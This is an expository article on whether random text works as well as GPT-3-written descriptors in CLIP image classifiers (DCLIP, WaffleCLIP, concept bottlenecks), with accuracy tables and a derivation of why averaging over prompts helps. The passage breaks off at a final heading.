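# Random words and nonsense descriptions as controls for language-model concepts in CLIP image classifiers

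## How CLIP classifies images with descriptions and concept lists

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, scores how well a text matches an image. Because the text can be anything, CLIP can sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on. A user lists the category names, and CLIP picks the one that best matches the image. From 2022 onwards, researchers also asked a language model such as GPT-3 what each category looks like, had CLIP score the image against the answers, and presented the high-scoring answers as the reason for the prediction. On this account, a classifier labels a picture "waffle" because the picture shows a grid pattern.

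Random words and nonsense descriptions are controls for that account. A researcher replaces the language model's text with dictionary words, strings of characters or descriptions of another category, keeps the rest of the classifier unchanged, and measures accuracy again. In several studies, accuracy was about the same. What this result means depends on how the classifier uses its text. Some classifiers average over many prompts that all contain the class name, without any training. Others drop the class name, compute a score for each concept on a list, and train a second layer on those scores.

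### CLIP scoring

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector of *d* numbers, where *d*, the embedding dimension, is the same for both. In ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP that many of the experiments use, *d* is 512. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders to move the vectors of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart.

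"Closer" here means a higher cosine similarity. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To classify an image, the user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {class}." The text encoder turns the prompt for class $c$ into a vector $t_c$, the image encoder turns the image into a vector $v$, and the prediction is the class whose prompt matches best:

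$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \; v \cdot t_c$$

The wording of the template affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label. They point out that the texts in CLIP's training data are seldom single words. A longer template can also clarify an ambiguous label. For example, "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet." shows that "boxer" means the dog rather than the athlete.

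Averaging each class's text vectors over 80 templates, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5 points. Averaging the scores or text vectors of several prompts for one class is called prompt ensembling. All 1,000 classes used the same 80 templates, so the gain did not come from knowledge of what a particular class looks like.

Radford and colleagues also describe the text encoder as generating the weights of a linear classifier from words. Each vector $t_c$ holds the weights for one class. A linear probe has the same mathematical form, but its weights are learned from labelled images. Linear probes are the usual way to measure how much class information the image vectors hold.

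### Averaging over descriptions: DCLIP and CuPL

The best-known method of the training-free kind comes from Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*. Later authors call it DCLIP. For every class, Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3 for the useful visual features that distinguish it in a photo. The answer is a list of descriptors, short phrases such as "a round shape" for a waffle. DCLIP attaches each descriptor to the class name in a prompt of the form "{class}, which (is/has/etc) {descriptor}", scores every prompt against the image, and takes the mean:

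$$\text{score}(c, x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|} \sum_{p \in D(c)} \phi(p, x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $D(c)$ is the set of descriptor prompts for class $c$, $|D(c)|$ is the number of prompts in that set, and $\phi(p,x)$ is the CLIP similarity between prompt $p$ and the image. The classifier picks the class with the highest mean similarity. Dividing by the number of prompts lets classes have lists of different lengths, and adding the scores lets an image fit a class even if it lacks a descriptor or two.

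Menon and Vondrick kept the class name in the prompt because a descriptor's meaning depends on the class. For example, a "long tail" on a mouse is shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP compares a photograph of a waffle with two plain prompts and gives "A photo of a waffle." 0.28 and "A photo of a pancake." 0.29. Plain CLIP gets it wrong. DCLIP has two descriptors for each class:

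| Prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|
| waffle, which has a grid pattern | 0.31 |
| waffle, which has a round shape | 0.28 |
| pancake, which has a smooth surface | 0.28 |
| pancake, which has a golden-brown colour | 0.27 |

The mean similarities are 0.295 for waffle and 0.275 for pancake, so DCLIP correctly predicts waffle. The grid pattern prompt scores 0.31, but it also contains the word "waffle", and the calculation does not separate the pattern's contribution from the name's. A user who looks down the column will still take the grid pattern as the reason for the prediction, and Menon and Vondrick offer the same reading. They call the classifier "explainable by construction" because it has to compute the descriptor similarities before it can predict anything.

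As part of their evidence for the method, they reported that DCLIP reached 62.97% accuracy on ImageNet with ViT-B/32, compared with 58.46% for CLIP with the category name. Much of that gap disappears when both kinds of prompt start with the same words. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, began both the plain prompt and the descriptor prompts with "A photo of a" and measured 62.01% for CLIP and 63.12% for DCLIP.

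Menon and Vondrick also argued that a user can correct the classifier by editing its text. GPT-3's descriptors for "wedding" mostly described the groom as wearing a tuxedo. When Menon and Vondrick added alternatives such as a dashiki or a kimono, the classifier recognised weddings from other cultures much more often. This is some evidence that the descriptors affect the classification, but the edit also changed the decision rule. The classifier now answered "wedding" if any one of the alternative descriptor sets scored highest, which gave that class several chances to be chosen.

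The descriptors varied in quality. Menon and Vondrick found that GPT-3 had listed tastes and smells for "jackfruit". For the ImageNet class "Vespa", a scooter, it had described a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian.

CuPL (Customized Prompts via Language models) describes each class in full sentences. In *What does a platypus look like?*, Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write captions such as "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes." For ImageNet, they asked GPT-3 five questions about each class and collected ten sentences per question, for a total of 50 per class. CuPL averages the 50 text vectors, rescales the average to length 1, and compares the image with that single vector. Apart from the rescaling, this is equivalent to DCLIP's arithmetic, because the mean of several dot products with $v$ equals the dot product of $v$ with the mean vector. With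 the larger ViT-L/14 model, CuPL reached 76.69% on ImageNet, against 75.54% for the 80 hand-written templates and 75.00% for DCLIP. Pratt and colleagues acknowledge that DCLIP has the advantage of letting a user inspect the similarity of each attribute separately.

### Scoring concepts first: label-free bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a classifier that first computes a score for each named concept and then predicts the class from those scores. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the constraint that the predicted class depends on the image only through the predicted concepts. If this constraint holds and each score measures the concept it is named after, a person can see from the scores why the classifier chose a class, and can correct a wrong score by hand.

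Early concept bottlenecks needed human labels for every concept. Their standard dataset is CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labeled by annotators for 312 visual attributes. Few other domains have a dataset labeled in this much detail. A label-free bottleneck instead gets its concept scores from a model such as CLIP, and usually gets its list of concepts from a language model.

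In the simplest version, the text encoder turns each of the $k$ concepts into a vector, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix $T$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns. For an image vector $v$, the concept scores are

$$s = Tv$$

so that each entry of $s$ is the cosine similarity between the image and one concept. A linear layer then turns the scores into a class, $\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \, (Ws)_c$, where $W$ holds one weight per concept for every class. Training on labelled images sets $W$. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, liken the first step to principal component analysis, the statistical method that re-describes data along a new set of axes. In a bottleneck the axes come from phrases.

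A toy case has two-dimensional vectors, three concepts and two birds, again with invented numbers. Let the image vector be $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.

| Concept | Text vector | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for pelican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red plumage | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 2 | −1 |
| long bill | (1, 0) | 0.6 | −1 | 2 |
| webbed feet | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cardinal scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0 and the pelican scores −1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. The classifier's output is "cardinal", and the explanation is that red plumage contributed 1.6. The word "cardinal" does not appear in the concept texts. The weight of 2, which links red plumage to cardinals, came from labelled photographs.

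*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduces LaBo (Language Guided Bottlenecks), which follows this recipe closely. Yang and colleagues collected 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, split them into shorter phrases with a second language model, and deleted the class names by string matching. A selection step then picks phrases that each match the images of few classes and together cover the range of candidates. LaBo keeps 50 phrases per class by default, so the 200 species of CUB yield 10,000 concepts, about twenty times the 512 dimensions of ViT-B/32. The concept scores are dot products of CLIP vectors, and only the class weights are trained. Before training, LaBo sets a higher starting weight between each concept and the class for which GPT-3 wrote it.

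When trained on all the training images, LaBo had an average accuracy of 85.72% over 11 datasets, and a linear probe had 87.38%. With one training image per class, LaBo had 63.35% and the linear probe had 51.69%. Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and interpretability may conflict less than people had believed.

Label-free CBM, from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), learns its concept layer, a matrix $W_c$ that takes the place of $T$. The image features need not come from CLIP. For CUB, they come from a ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier already trained on the birds. Training adjusts $W_c$ until each concept's scores across the training images follow the pattern of CLIP's scores for the same concept text. The method discards any concept whose match stays below 0.45. A final layer then learns the classes under a penalty that leaves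 only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, few enough for a person to read.

Oikarinen and colleagues also kept their lists much shorter. They removed concepts longer than 30 characters, concepts too similar to a class name (which "would defeat the purpose of an explanation"), near-duplicates, and concepts that had no high CLIP score with any training image. That left 211 concepts for CUB and 4,505 for ImageNet. Accuracy on CUB was 74.31%, compared with 76.70% for the original network.

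The practice has continued since GPT-3. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still queries a language model class by class and applies the same limits on length and similarity. Such filters miss some unsuitable concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) identifies "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "loud, rasping voice" among the published bird concepts from Label-free CBM, and a phrase about the painter Grandma Moses among those from LaBo. A photograph cannot show a mineral's hardness or a bird's voice, but the classifier still computes a score for each.

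### Kinds of random text

"Random" covers several substitutions in this literature, and they remove different things.

- Random characters have no meaning at all. WaffleCLIP, the method of Roth and colleagues, keeps DCLIP's prompt and puts strings such as "jmhj, !J#m" where the descriptor stood. The average class name in the dataset sets the number and length of the strings.
- Random dictionary words have meanings, but irrelevant ones. WaffleCLIP uses pairs like "foot loud" alongside its character strings. For bottlenecks, Yan and colleagues made concepts out of one to five words from the whole English vocabulary, and *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses random phrases as its baseline without semantic content.
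- Reassigned descriptors are real language-model descriptors, given out without regard to the class. Roth and colleagues did this by giving every class the same random set, by drawing a separate random set for each class, and by swapping whole lists between classes. A swapped list is a harsher test than the other two, because the class then carries a coherent description of something else.
- Shuffled words keep a class's own vocabulary and destroy the phrases. Roth and colleagues scrambled the words within each class's descriptors, so "grid" would still go with "waffle".
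- Gaussian vectors do away with text. In one analysis, *VLG-CBM* (2024) fills the concept layer with numbers from a standard normal distribution and never trains it. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) likewise uses random projections as a control.

These substitutions test something different in DCLIP than in a bottleneck. DCLIP's prompts still contain the class name, so CLIP can match the image to "waffle" whatever text follows it. If accuracy doesn't drop, the real descriptors contributed no more to it than arbitrary variation around the name does. A bottleneck's texts don't contain the class name, so the link to the classes has to be learned from labelled images, through $W$. There, the substitution tests whether training can reach the same accuracy with scores for irrelevant texts as with scores for relevant ones. The result could depend on how many texts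 there are and how much freedom the final layer has. These factors don't affect DCLIP in the same way, because it involves no training.

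## Random words and characters in zero-shot prompts

Roth and colleagues built WaffleCLIP to test whether the meaning of GPT-3's descriptors contributed to DCLIP's gain over plain CLIP. They had reason to doubt it, because some descriptors for the same class, such as "steamed" and "fried", were unlikely to apply together, and GPT-3 had listed "webbed feet" for Peking duck, a dish.

The name WaffleCLIP refers to waffling around the class name. Like DCLIP, it is a zero-shot classifier and therefore needs no labelled images of the classes it distinguishes.

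### How WaffleCLIP builds its prompts

A WaffleCLIP prompt has the form "A photo of a {class}, which (is/has/etc) {random sequence}." Two of the prompts for waffle could be:

- A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m.
- A photo of a waffle, which has foot loud.

The prompts for pancake have the same two endings. Every class gets the same random text, so the prompts of two classes differ only in the class name.

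The random text is as long as the dataset's average class name. If the names average two words of four characters each, the random text looks like "aks@, pg2f". With this rule, Roth and colleagues did not have to tune the length on each dataset.

By default, WaffleCLIP uses 30 prompts per class, 15 with random-word descriptors and 15 with random-character descriptors, and averages their similarities as DCLIP does. Accuracy varies somewhat with the random sequences, so Roth and colleagues ran each experiment with seven random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation.

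DCLIP averages over fewer prompts than WaffleCLIP, using at most 13 descriptors per class according to *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024). The extra prompts give WaffleCLIP an advantage in principle, but probably not a decisive one. Roth and colleagues found that four pairs of random descriptors, or eight prompts, gave competitive accuracy, and even one pair beat plain CLIP.

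### Accuracy with random text

The main comparison uses ViT-B/32 and the eight datasets that Menon and Vondrick used to test DCLIP. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, and the last column shows the standard deviation over the seven seeds.

| Dataset | CLIP | DCLIP | WaffleCLIP | Seed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.01 | 63.12 | 63.31 | 0.09 |
| ImageNetV2 (a second test set for ImageNet) | 54.71 | 55.82 | 55.92 | 0.08 |
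| CUB (birds) | 51.28 | 52.47 | 52.38 | 0.12 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.78 | 43.29 | 44.31 | 1.07 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 39.12 | 40.47 | 40.56 | 0.07 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 82.59 | 82.79 | 83.25 | 0.21 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 85.06 | 86.54 | 85.70 | 0.25 |
| DTD (textures) | 43.18 | 43.99 | 43.16 | 0.25 |
| Average | 57.34 | 58.56 | 58.57 | |

On average, WaffleCLIP performs as well as DCLIP. Roth and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from averaging over many prompts that contain the class name, and that researchers had probably overestimated how much the descriptors' meaning matters.

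However, both methods improve on plain CLIP only slightly, by about 1.2 percentage points on average. EuroSAT accounts for 36% of WaffleCLIP's total gain across the eight datasets (3.53 of 9.86 points). Without EuroSAT, the average gain is 0.90 points for WaffleCLIP and 1.04 for DCLIP.

EuroSAT is also where the choice of random text matters most. WaffleCLIP's accuracy there ranges from 42.15% to 45.71% depending on the seed, according to the result files in Roth's (2023) code repository. That range runs from more than a point below DCLIP to more than two points above it. On each of the other datasets, the standard deviation across seeds is 0.25 points or less, so the modest gains of more than a point on ImageNet, ImageNetV2, CUB and Places365 are unlikely to come from a lucky choice of random text.

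However, DCLIP beats WaffleCLIP on two datasets, by 0.84 points on Oxford Pets and by 0.83 on DTD, where WaffleCLIP does no better than plain CLIP.

Roth and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other CLIP models: the larger ViT-L/14, and ResNet50, whose image encoder has an older, convolutional design. They also tested random words and random characters separately. These are the averages over the same eight datasets:

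| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.34 | 67.34 | 52.51 |
| DCLIP | 58.56 | 69.14 | 54.77 |
| WaffleCLIP, words and characters | 58.57 | 68.95 | 54.20 |
| WaffleCLIP, words only | 58.18 | 68.73 | 55.24 |
| WaffleCLIP, characters only | 58.59 | 68.02 | 53.79 |

DCLIP is slightly ahead on both of the added models, by 0.19 points on ViT-L/14 and 0.57 on ResNet50. Nearly two thirds of the ResNet50 difference comes from EuroSAT. On both models, DCLIP also leads on Oxford Pets and DTD, by between 1.4 and 2.7 points. These leads are larger than on ViT-B/32, so they are probably not a fluke of that model.

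The kind of random text also affects accuracy, but not in the same direction on every model. Random words alone beat DCLIP on ResNet50, but on ViT-B/32 they scored slightly lower than random characters alone. Roth and colleagues made the mixture their default because it was the most consistent across models. The near-perfect tie on ViT-B/32 is partly luck, because a different kind of random text can move the average by a point or more on the other models. Still, all nine averages for random text are higher than plain CLIP's on the same model.

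### Reassigning and shuffling real descriptors

Random characters differ from GPT-3's descriptors in more than relevance, since they aren't even language. Roth and colleagues therefore also tested reassigned and shuffled descriptors, which keep GPT-3's own words. These are the averages over the eight datasets:

| Descriptors attached to each class | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
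| None (plain CLIP) | 57.34 | 67.34 | 52.51 |
| Its own (DCLIP) | 58.56 | 69.14 | 54.77 |
| One random set, shared by all classes | 58.16 | 68.80 | 54.71 |
| One shared random set, twice as large | 58.29 | 69.18 | 55.02 |
| A separate random set | 56.82 | 67.57 | 53.32 |
| A separate random set, five times as large | 58.02 | 68.93 | 54.90 |
| Its own, with the words shuffled | 57.55 | 67.91 | 54.31 |
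| Another class's complete list | 55.03 | 65.69 | 51.72 |

A random set of descriptors shared by every class performs close to DCLIP when both use the same average number of descriptors per class. On ViT-B/32, DCLIP scores 0.40 points higher. With twice as many shared descriptors, that difference shrinks to 0.27 points, and the random set scores slightly higher than DCLIP on the other two models.

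Separate random sets do worse, scoring 1.74 points below DCLIP on ViT-B/32 and also below plain CLIP. Most of the deficit against DCLIP seems to come from uneven draws, and only a minority from the loss of relevant text. A phrase that happens to raise the similarity to most images helps only the class that drew it, whereas this advantage largely cancels out when all classes have the same phrases. A larger set should reduce the imbalance, and with five times as many descriptors the deficit does fall to 0.54 points. The comparison therefore gives the descriptors limited support, even though it changes only which class gets which text.

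Swapping whole descriptor lists between classes reduced accuracy below plain CLIP on all three models, by 2.31 points on ViT-B/32. This shows that CLIP does not ignore the text after the class name, because if it did, another class's list would do no more harm than random characters. Roth and colleagues point out that descriptors often contain keywords for their class, so a swapped list puts another class's keywords into the prompts.

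Swapping the descriptor lists lowered accuracy on some datasets but not others. With ViT-B/32, swapped lists scored below plain CLIP by 7.15 points on EuroSAT, 4.76 on DTD and 3.60 on Places365. On CUB, accuracy was between 52.18% and 52.72% with every version of the descriptors, whether GPT-3 had written them for the right bird or the wrong one. WaffleCLIP's 52.38% falls in the same range, and plain CLIP reached 51.28%. GPT-3's descriptions of individual species were not measurably better on birds than swapped descriptions or WaffleCLIP, even though they seem like the most informative kind of descriptor.

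EuroSAT results again varied widely between seeds. With swapped lists on ResNet50, Roth's seven runs ranged from 21.8% to 35.9%, so the result depended heavily on which land uses exchanged descriptions. With EuroSAT excluded, swapped lists still score 1.62 points below plain CLIP on ViT-B/32, so the harm from swapping doesn't come from this dataset alone.

These experiments also help explain DCLIP's lead over WaffleCLIP on Oxford Pets. One random set of real descriptors, shared by all breeds, reached 87.04% on ViT-B/32, compared with 86.54% for DCLIP. Descriptors of the wrong breed therefore work as well as those of the right one, but nonsense does not, plausibly because any phrase about a dog or a cat makes clear that "boxer" is an animal. On DTD, a dataset of textures, DCLIP beats the shared set on all three models, by 0.24 to 1.44 points. Of the eight datasets, DTD is therefore the most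 likely to show a real, if small, benefit from giving each class its own description.

### Further datasets and shifted images

Roth and colleagues added three datasets that Menon and Vondrick had not used, and three test sets whose images differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, ImageNet-S contains sketches, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. All results are for ViT-B/32.

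| Dataset | CLIP | DCLIP | WaffleCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 62.89 | 64.01 | 66.27 |
| FGVCAircraft | 24.99 | 26.94 | 25.66 |
| Stanford Cars | 58.54 | 57.08 | 58.91 |
| ImageNet-R | 65.97 | 65.12 | 67.31 |
| ImageNet-S | 40.73 | 41.09 | 42.00 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.63 | 29.19 | 31.52 |

Random text beat DCLIP's real descriptors on five of the six datasets. It also improved on plain CLIP on all six, while DCLIP did so on only three. The gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, 1.34 and 1.89 points, were larger than the gain on ImageNet.

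On Stanford Cars, DCLIP scored 1.46 points lower than plain CLIP. Roth and colleagues suspect that this is because the descriptors are coarser than the classes. GPT-3 describes the BMW 1 Series and the BMW Active Hybrid with similar BMW features, which makes their prompts more alike and the cars harder to tell apart. Random text adds no feature that only those two classes share.

Aircraft are the exception, which is odd because some of the descriptors are wrong. For the Tornado, a fighter jet, GPT-3 described a rotating, funnel-shaped cloud with heavy precipitation. For the A300, an airliner, it listed "two lens ports" and "a mode dial", which belong on a camera. Other descriptors were sensible, such as the T-tail of the EMB-120. DCLIP's gain of 1.95 points on this dataset suggests that the sensible descriptors helped more than the wrong ones hurt, but Roth and colleagues did not test this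 directly.

Over all eleven datasets, without the three shifted test sets, CLIP averages 55.01%, DCLIP 56.05% and WaffleCLIP 56.31%. DCLIP's average gain over CLIP falls to about one point, while WaffleCLIP's rises to 1.3 points.

### Where meaning still helps

Roth and colleagues found that the meaning of a prompt can still help, and that a single word naming the general category is a more effective way to supply it. To find this word, they gave GPT-3 a dataset's class names and asked what the classes had in common. The answers included "food" for Food101, "breed" for Oxford Pets and "land use" for EuroSAT. A prompt then reads "A photo of a food: a waffle." For ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and DTD, GPT-3 returned only generic answers such as "object", so they left those datasets' prompts unchanged.

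With one such prompt per class, CLIP's average accuracy on ViT-B/32 rose from 57.34% to 58.96%. This is higher than the averages for DCLIP and WaffleCLIP, although the category word changed the prompts on only five of the eight datasets. Roth and colleagues attribute the gain to class names that are ambiguous, such as "boxer", or very general, such as EuroSAT's "industrial" and "residential".

EuroSAT also contributes most of the improvement in this average. Its accuracy rose from 40.78% to 48.86%, which accounts for 62% of the total. As a control, Roth and colleagues swapped the category words between datasets. With "food" in place of "land use", plain CLIP still reached 47.81% on EuroSAT's satellite images, so nearly all of the largest gain appears even with a word that makes no sense for them.

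For Food101 and Oxford Pets, the control supports Roth and colleagues' explanation. "Food" raised accuracy on Food101 from 82.59% to 84.66%, while "breed" lowered it to 79.41%. On Oxford Pets, "breed" raised accuracy from 85.06% to 86.73%, while "place" lowered it to 79.91%. On CUB, the correct word "bird" gave slightly lower accuracy than "land use" and "food", and they leave the reason as an open question.

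Category words can also be added to WaffleCLIP's random text. This combination averages 59.68% on ViT-B/32, calculated from the per-dataset figures; the average printed in the paper is 59.47%. On ViT-L/14, adding category words raised the average by only 0.17 points. Roth and colleagues suggest that the larger model may already recover the usual sense of a class name without category words.

The best result on ViT-B/32, 60.21%, came from combining random text, GPT-3 descriptors and category words. In the paper, Roth and colleagues credit the GPT-3 descriptors with the rise from WaffleCLIP's 58.57%, but the prompts that produced the 60.21% also contain category words. In Roth's result files, runs with only random text and GPT-3 descriptors average 58.93%. The descriptors alone therefore add 0.36 points to WaffleCLIP on this model, and most of the remaining rise depends on the category words.

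Those 0.36 points may still reflect a real contribution. In these runs, real descriptors replaced half of the random ones, so the number of prompts did not grow. On all three models, the mixture beat the better of DCLIP and WaffleCLIP by 0.34 to 0.39 points.

Roth and colleagues also found that methods with equal accuracy can make different predictions. They counted how many images changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, when they replaced plain CLIP with each method. DCLIP changed considerably more predictions than WaffleCLIP, even on EuroSAT and Food101, where WaffleCLIP was more accurate. Real descriptors thus affect predictions for individual images more than random text does, but on these datasets many of the changes are for the worse. Roth and colleagues describe the real descriptors as a different form of structured noise.

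### Later results and newer encoders

Later papers have cited the finding more often than they have rerun the experiment. Ma and colleagues compared methods on seven datasets, and their WaffleCLIP accuracies match those published in 2023 to the second decimal, which indicates that they copied the numbers. They did run DCLIP themselves, and got 47.33% on EuroSAT, where Roth and colleagues had reported 43.29%. This difference is larger than WaffleCLIP's entire gain on EuroSAT, which is another reason not to rely on that dataset.

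In the same comparison, a method that uses real descriptions did better than random text. FuDD, by Esfandiarpoor and Bach, asks a language model to describe the differences between classes that are easily confused. It beat WaffleCLIP on all seven datasets, by 0.83 to 1.92 points, but used up to 1,842 descriptions per class, compared with WaffleCLIP's 30. Ma and colleagues note that with so many prompts it is hard to tell whether the gain comes from the information in the descriptions or the size of the ensemble. A control with 1,842 random descriptors would help to settle this.

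Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran new experiments with ViT-L/14 on two bird datasets, CUB and NABirds, and on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday objects and animals. They tested random character strings combined with a category word, and a shared pool of randomly chosen real descriptors. Both were about as accurate as the original DCLIP descriptors. The random texts did much worse on a separate measure of whether the descriptor scores group similar images together when the class names are removed.

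All of these experiments use CLIP models from the 2021 generation. No one appears to have published WaffleCLIP results for newer encoders such as SigLIP, a successor to CLIP with a different training objective, so the accuracy figures apply only to the older models.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence about newer encoders in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*. They tested SigLIP 2 on ImageNet with seven hand-written templates. The class name alone gave 83.38% accuracy, the best single template gave 84.53%, and averaging all seven gave 85.03%. Averaging produced the same pattern of improvement in all five encoders they compared, including CLIP.

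SigLIP 2 also responds to irrelevant wording in ways that are hard to predict. The template "a origami {class name}" was among the worst overall, at 79.94%, but it reached 84% on the class "polecat", where the next best template managed 52%, even though ImageNet contains no origami polecats. Volkov and colleagues report that only 32% of the images in that class are correctly labelled, and that such unexpected results tend to occur in badly labelled classes.

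Averaging over prompts therefore still raises accuracy on current encoders, and WaffleCLIP also relies on this averaging. But hand-written templates are grammatical English, and an encoder with a different text model could process "jmhj, !J#m" quite differently from CLIP. It is an open question whether random text still works as well as a language model's descriptions on these encoders.

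## Why averaging over nonsense prompts raises accuracy

The words around a class name shift its text vector differently for different classes, so with a single prompt, some classes match an image too well and others not well enough. Averaging over many prompts cancels part of this error, whether or not the added words mean anything. Ma and colleagues describe this as a smoothing effect.

Roth and colleagues identified averaging as the main cause of WaffleCLIP's gain, but they did not derive this mathematically. The derivation below uses a decomposition from *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023), a study of how CLIP's text vectors combine attributes with objects.

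### Decomposing the text vectors

Let $t_{c,r}$ be the text vector for class $c$ with added text $r$, for example "waffle" with "which has jmhj, !J#m". It is the sum of four vectors:

$$t_{c,r} = m + a_c + b_r + e_{c,r}$$

- $m$ is the average over all classes and all the texts that the random generator could produce.
- $a_c$, the class part, is the difference between $m$ and the average for class $c$ over all added texts.
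- $b_r$, the text part, is the difference between $m$ and the average for text $r$ over all classes.
- $e_{c,r}$, the interaction, is whatever remains.

Any table of vectors has such a decomposition, so the equation requires no assumptions about CLIP. Trager and colleagues prove that averaging this way gives the closest possible approximation without an interaction.

Suppose a classifier averages the scores of $R$ added texts, and every class gets the same $R$ texts. For an image vector $v$, the score of class $c$ is

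$$s_c = v \cdot m + v \cdot a_c + v \cdot \bar{b} + v \cdot \bar{e}_c$$

where $\bar{b}$ and $\bar{e}_c$ are the averages of the text parts and interactions over the $R$ texts. The prediction depends only on the differences between class scores:

$$s_c - s_{c'} = v \cdot (a_c - a_{c'}) + v \cdot (\bar{e}_c - \bar{e}_{c'})$$

Both $m$ and $\bar{b}$ are the same for every class, so they cancel when classes are compared. For example, a string that lowers the similarity of all prompts by 0.03 changes no prediction. The interactions don't cancel, but averaging shrinks them. A class's interactions average to zero over all possible texts, and with $R$ independently drawn texts, the variance of $\bar{e}_c$ is $1/R$ of the variance for a single text.

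Plain CLIP uses a single prompt with no added text, so its interactions aren't reduced by averaging. Averaging helps if the class parts predict the correct class better than that single prompt does, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. An interaction is useful if, for example, "grid pattern" raises the score of "waffle" more than that of "pancake" on photographs of waffles. With random strings, there is no obvious reason for the interaction to favour the correct class.

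### A two-class example

In the first section's example, plain CLIP scored a photograph of a waffle 0.28 for "waffle" and 0.29 for "pancake". Suppose the class parts and $m$ together contribute 0.290 for waffle and 0.280 for pancake. All the numbers are invented.

| Added text | Text part | Interaction, waffle | Interaction, pancake | Waffle score | Pancake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain CLIP) | 0 | −0.010 | +0.010 | 0.280 | 0.290 |
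| jmhj, !J#m | −0.030 | −0.012 | +0.006 | 0.248 | 0.256 |
| foot loud | −0.010 | +0.004 | −0.003 | 0.284 | 0.267 |
| aks@, pg2f | −0.020 | +0.005 | −0.006 | 0.275 | 0.254 |

Plain CLIP misclassifies the waffle image as pancake, and so does CLIP with only the random text "jmhj, !J#m". Averaged over the three random texts, waffle scores 0.269 and pancake 0.259, so the prediction is correct. The text parts lower both averages by 0.020, so they don't affect the comparison. The interactions average −0.001 for each class, so the 0.010 gap comes from the class parts.

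If the class parts had favoured pancake, averaging would have made the wrong answer more stable. Averaging also doesn't change the prediction for an image that every prompt already classifies the same way, so the gain must come from images whose predicted class depends on the wording.

### Normalisation and the size of the interaction

CLIP scales every text vector to length 1. Even if the encoder simply added a class part and a text part, this scaling would shrink the class part by an amount that depends on both, creating an interaction between them. The equation still holds for the rescaled vectors, but it does not determine how small the interaction is.

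Exact cancellation of $\bar{b}$ also requires the classifier to average scores, as DCLIP and WaffleCLIP do. CuPL and the usual procedure for hand-written templates, given as a formula in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), rescale each class's average text vector to length 1, which divides the class's score by the vector's original length. That length is shorter when the class's prompts point in more varied directions, so it can differ between classes, and the shared text part cancels only approximately.

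The choice between the two procedures can affect accuracy. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) compared them using descriptions from a language model. Averaging the vectors lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on Food101 and CUB, while averaging the scores lowered it by 1 to 3 points on two other datasets.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested how additive the text encoders are using 5,000 word pairs such as "bird" and "swamp". They compared the vector for a prompt with both words to the sum of the separate words' vectors. The cosine similarity was 0.87 to 0.91 for three CLIP models and 0.85 to 0.93 for two SigLIP 2 models.

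These values are weaker evidence than they look. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the separate vectors for the two words had a similarity of 0.61, and two unit vectors that similar each have a similarity of 0.90 with their sum. An encoder that ignored "swamp" would therefore also get the measured value of 0.90.

Trager and colleagues provide a more useful test, because they measured classification accuracy. They used two datasets whose images are labeled with both an attribute and an object. For each object, they averaged the vectors of prompts of the form "an image of a [attribute] [object]" over all the attributes, most of which are wrong for any given image. ViT-L/14 identified the object in 50.8% of MIT-States images with the averaged vectors and 49.3% with a plain prompt naming the object. On UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, the figures were 55.3% and 51.0%. The procedure is the same as WaffleCLIP's,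 but with real adjectives in place of random text.

### Why a shared random set beats separate ones

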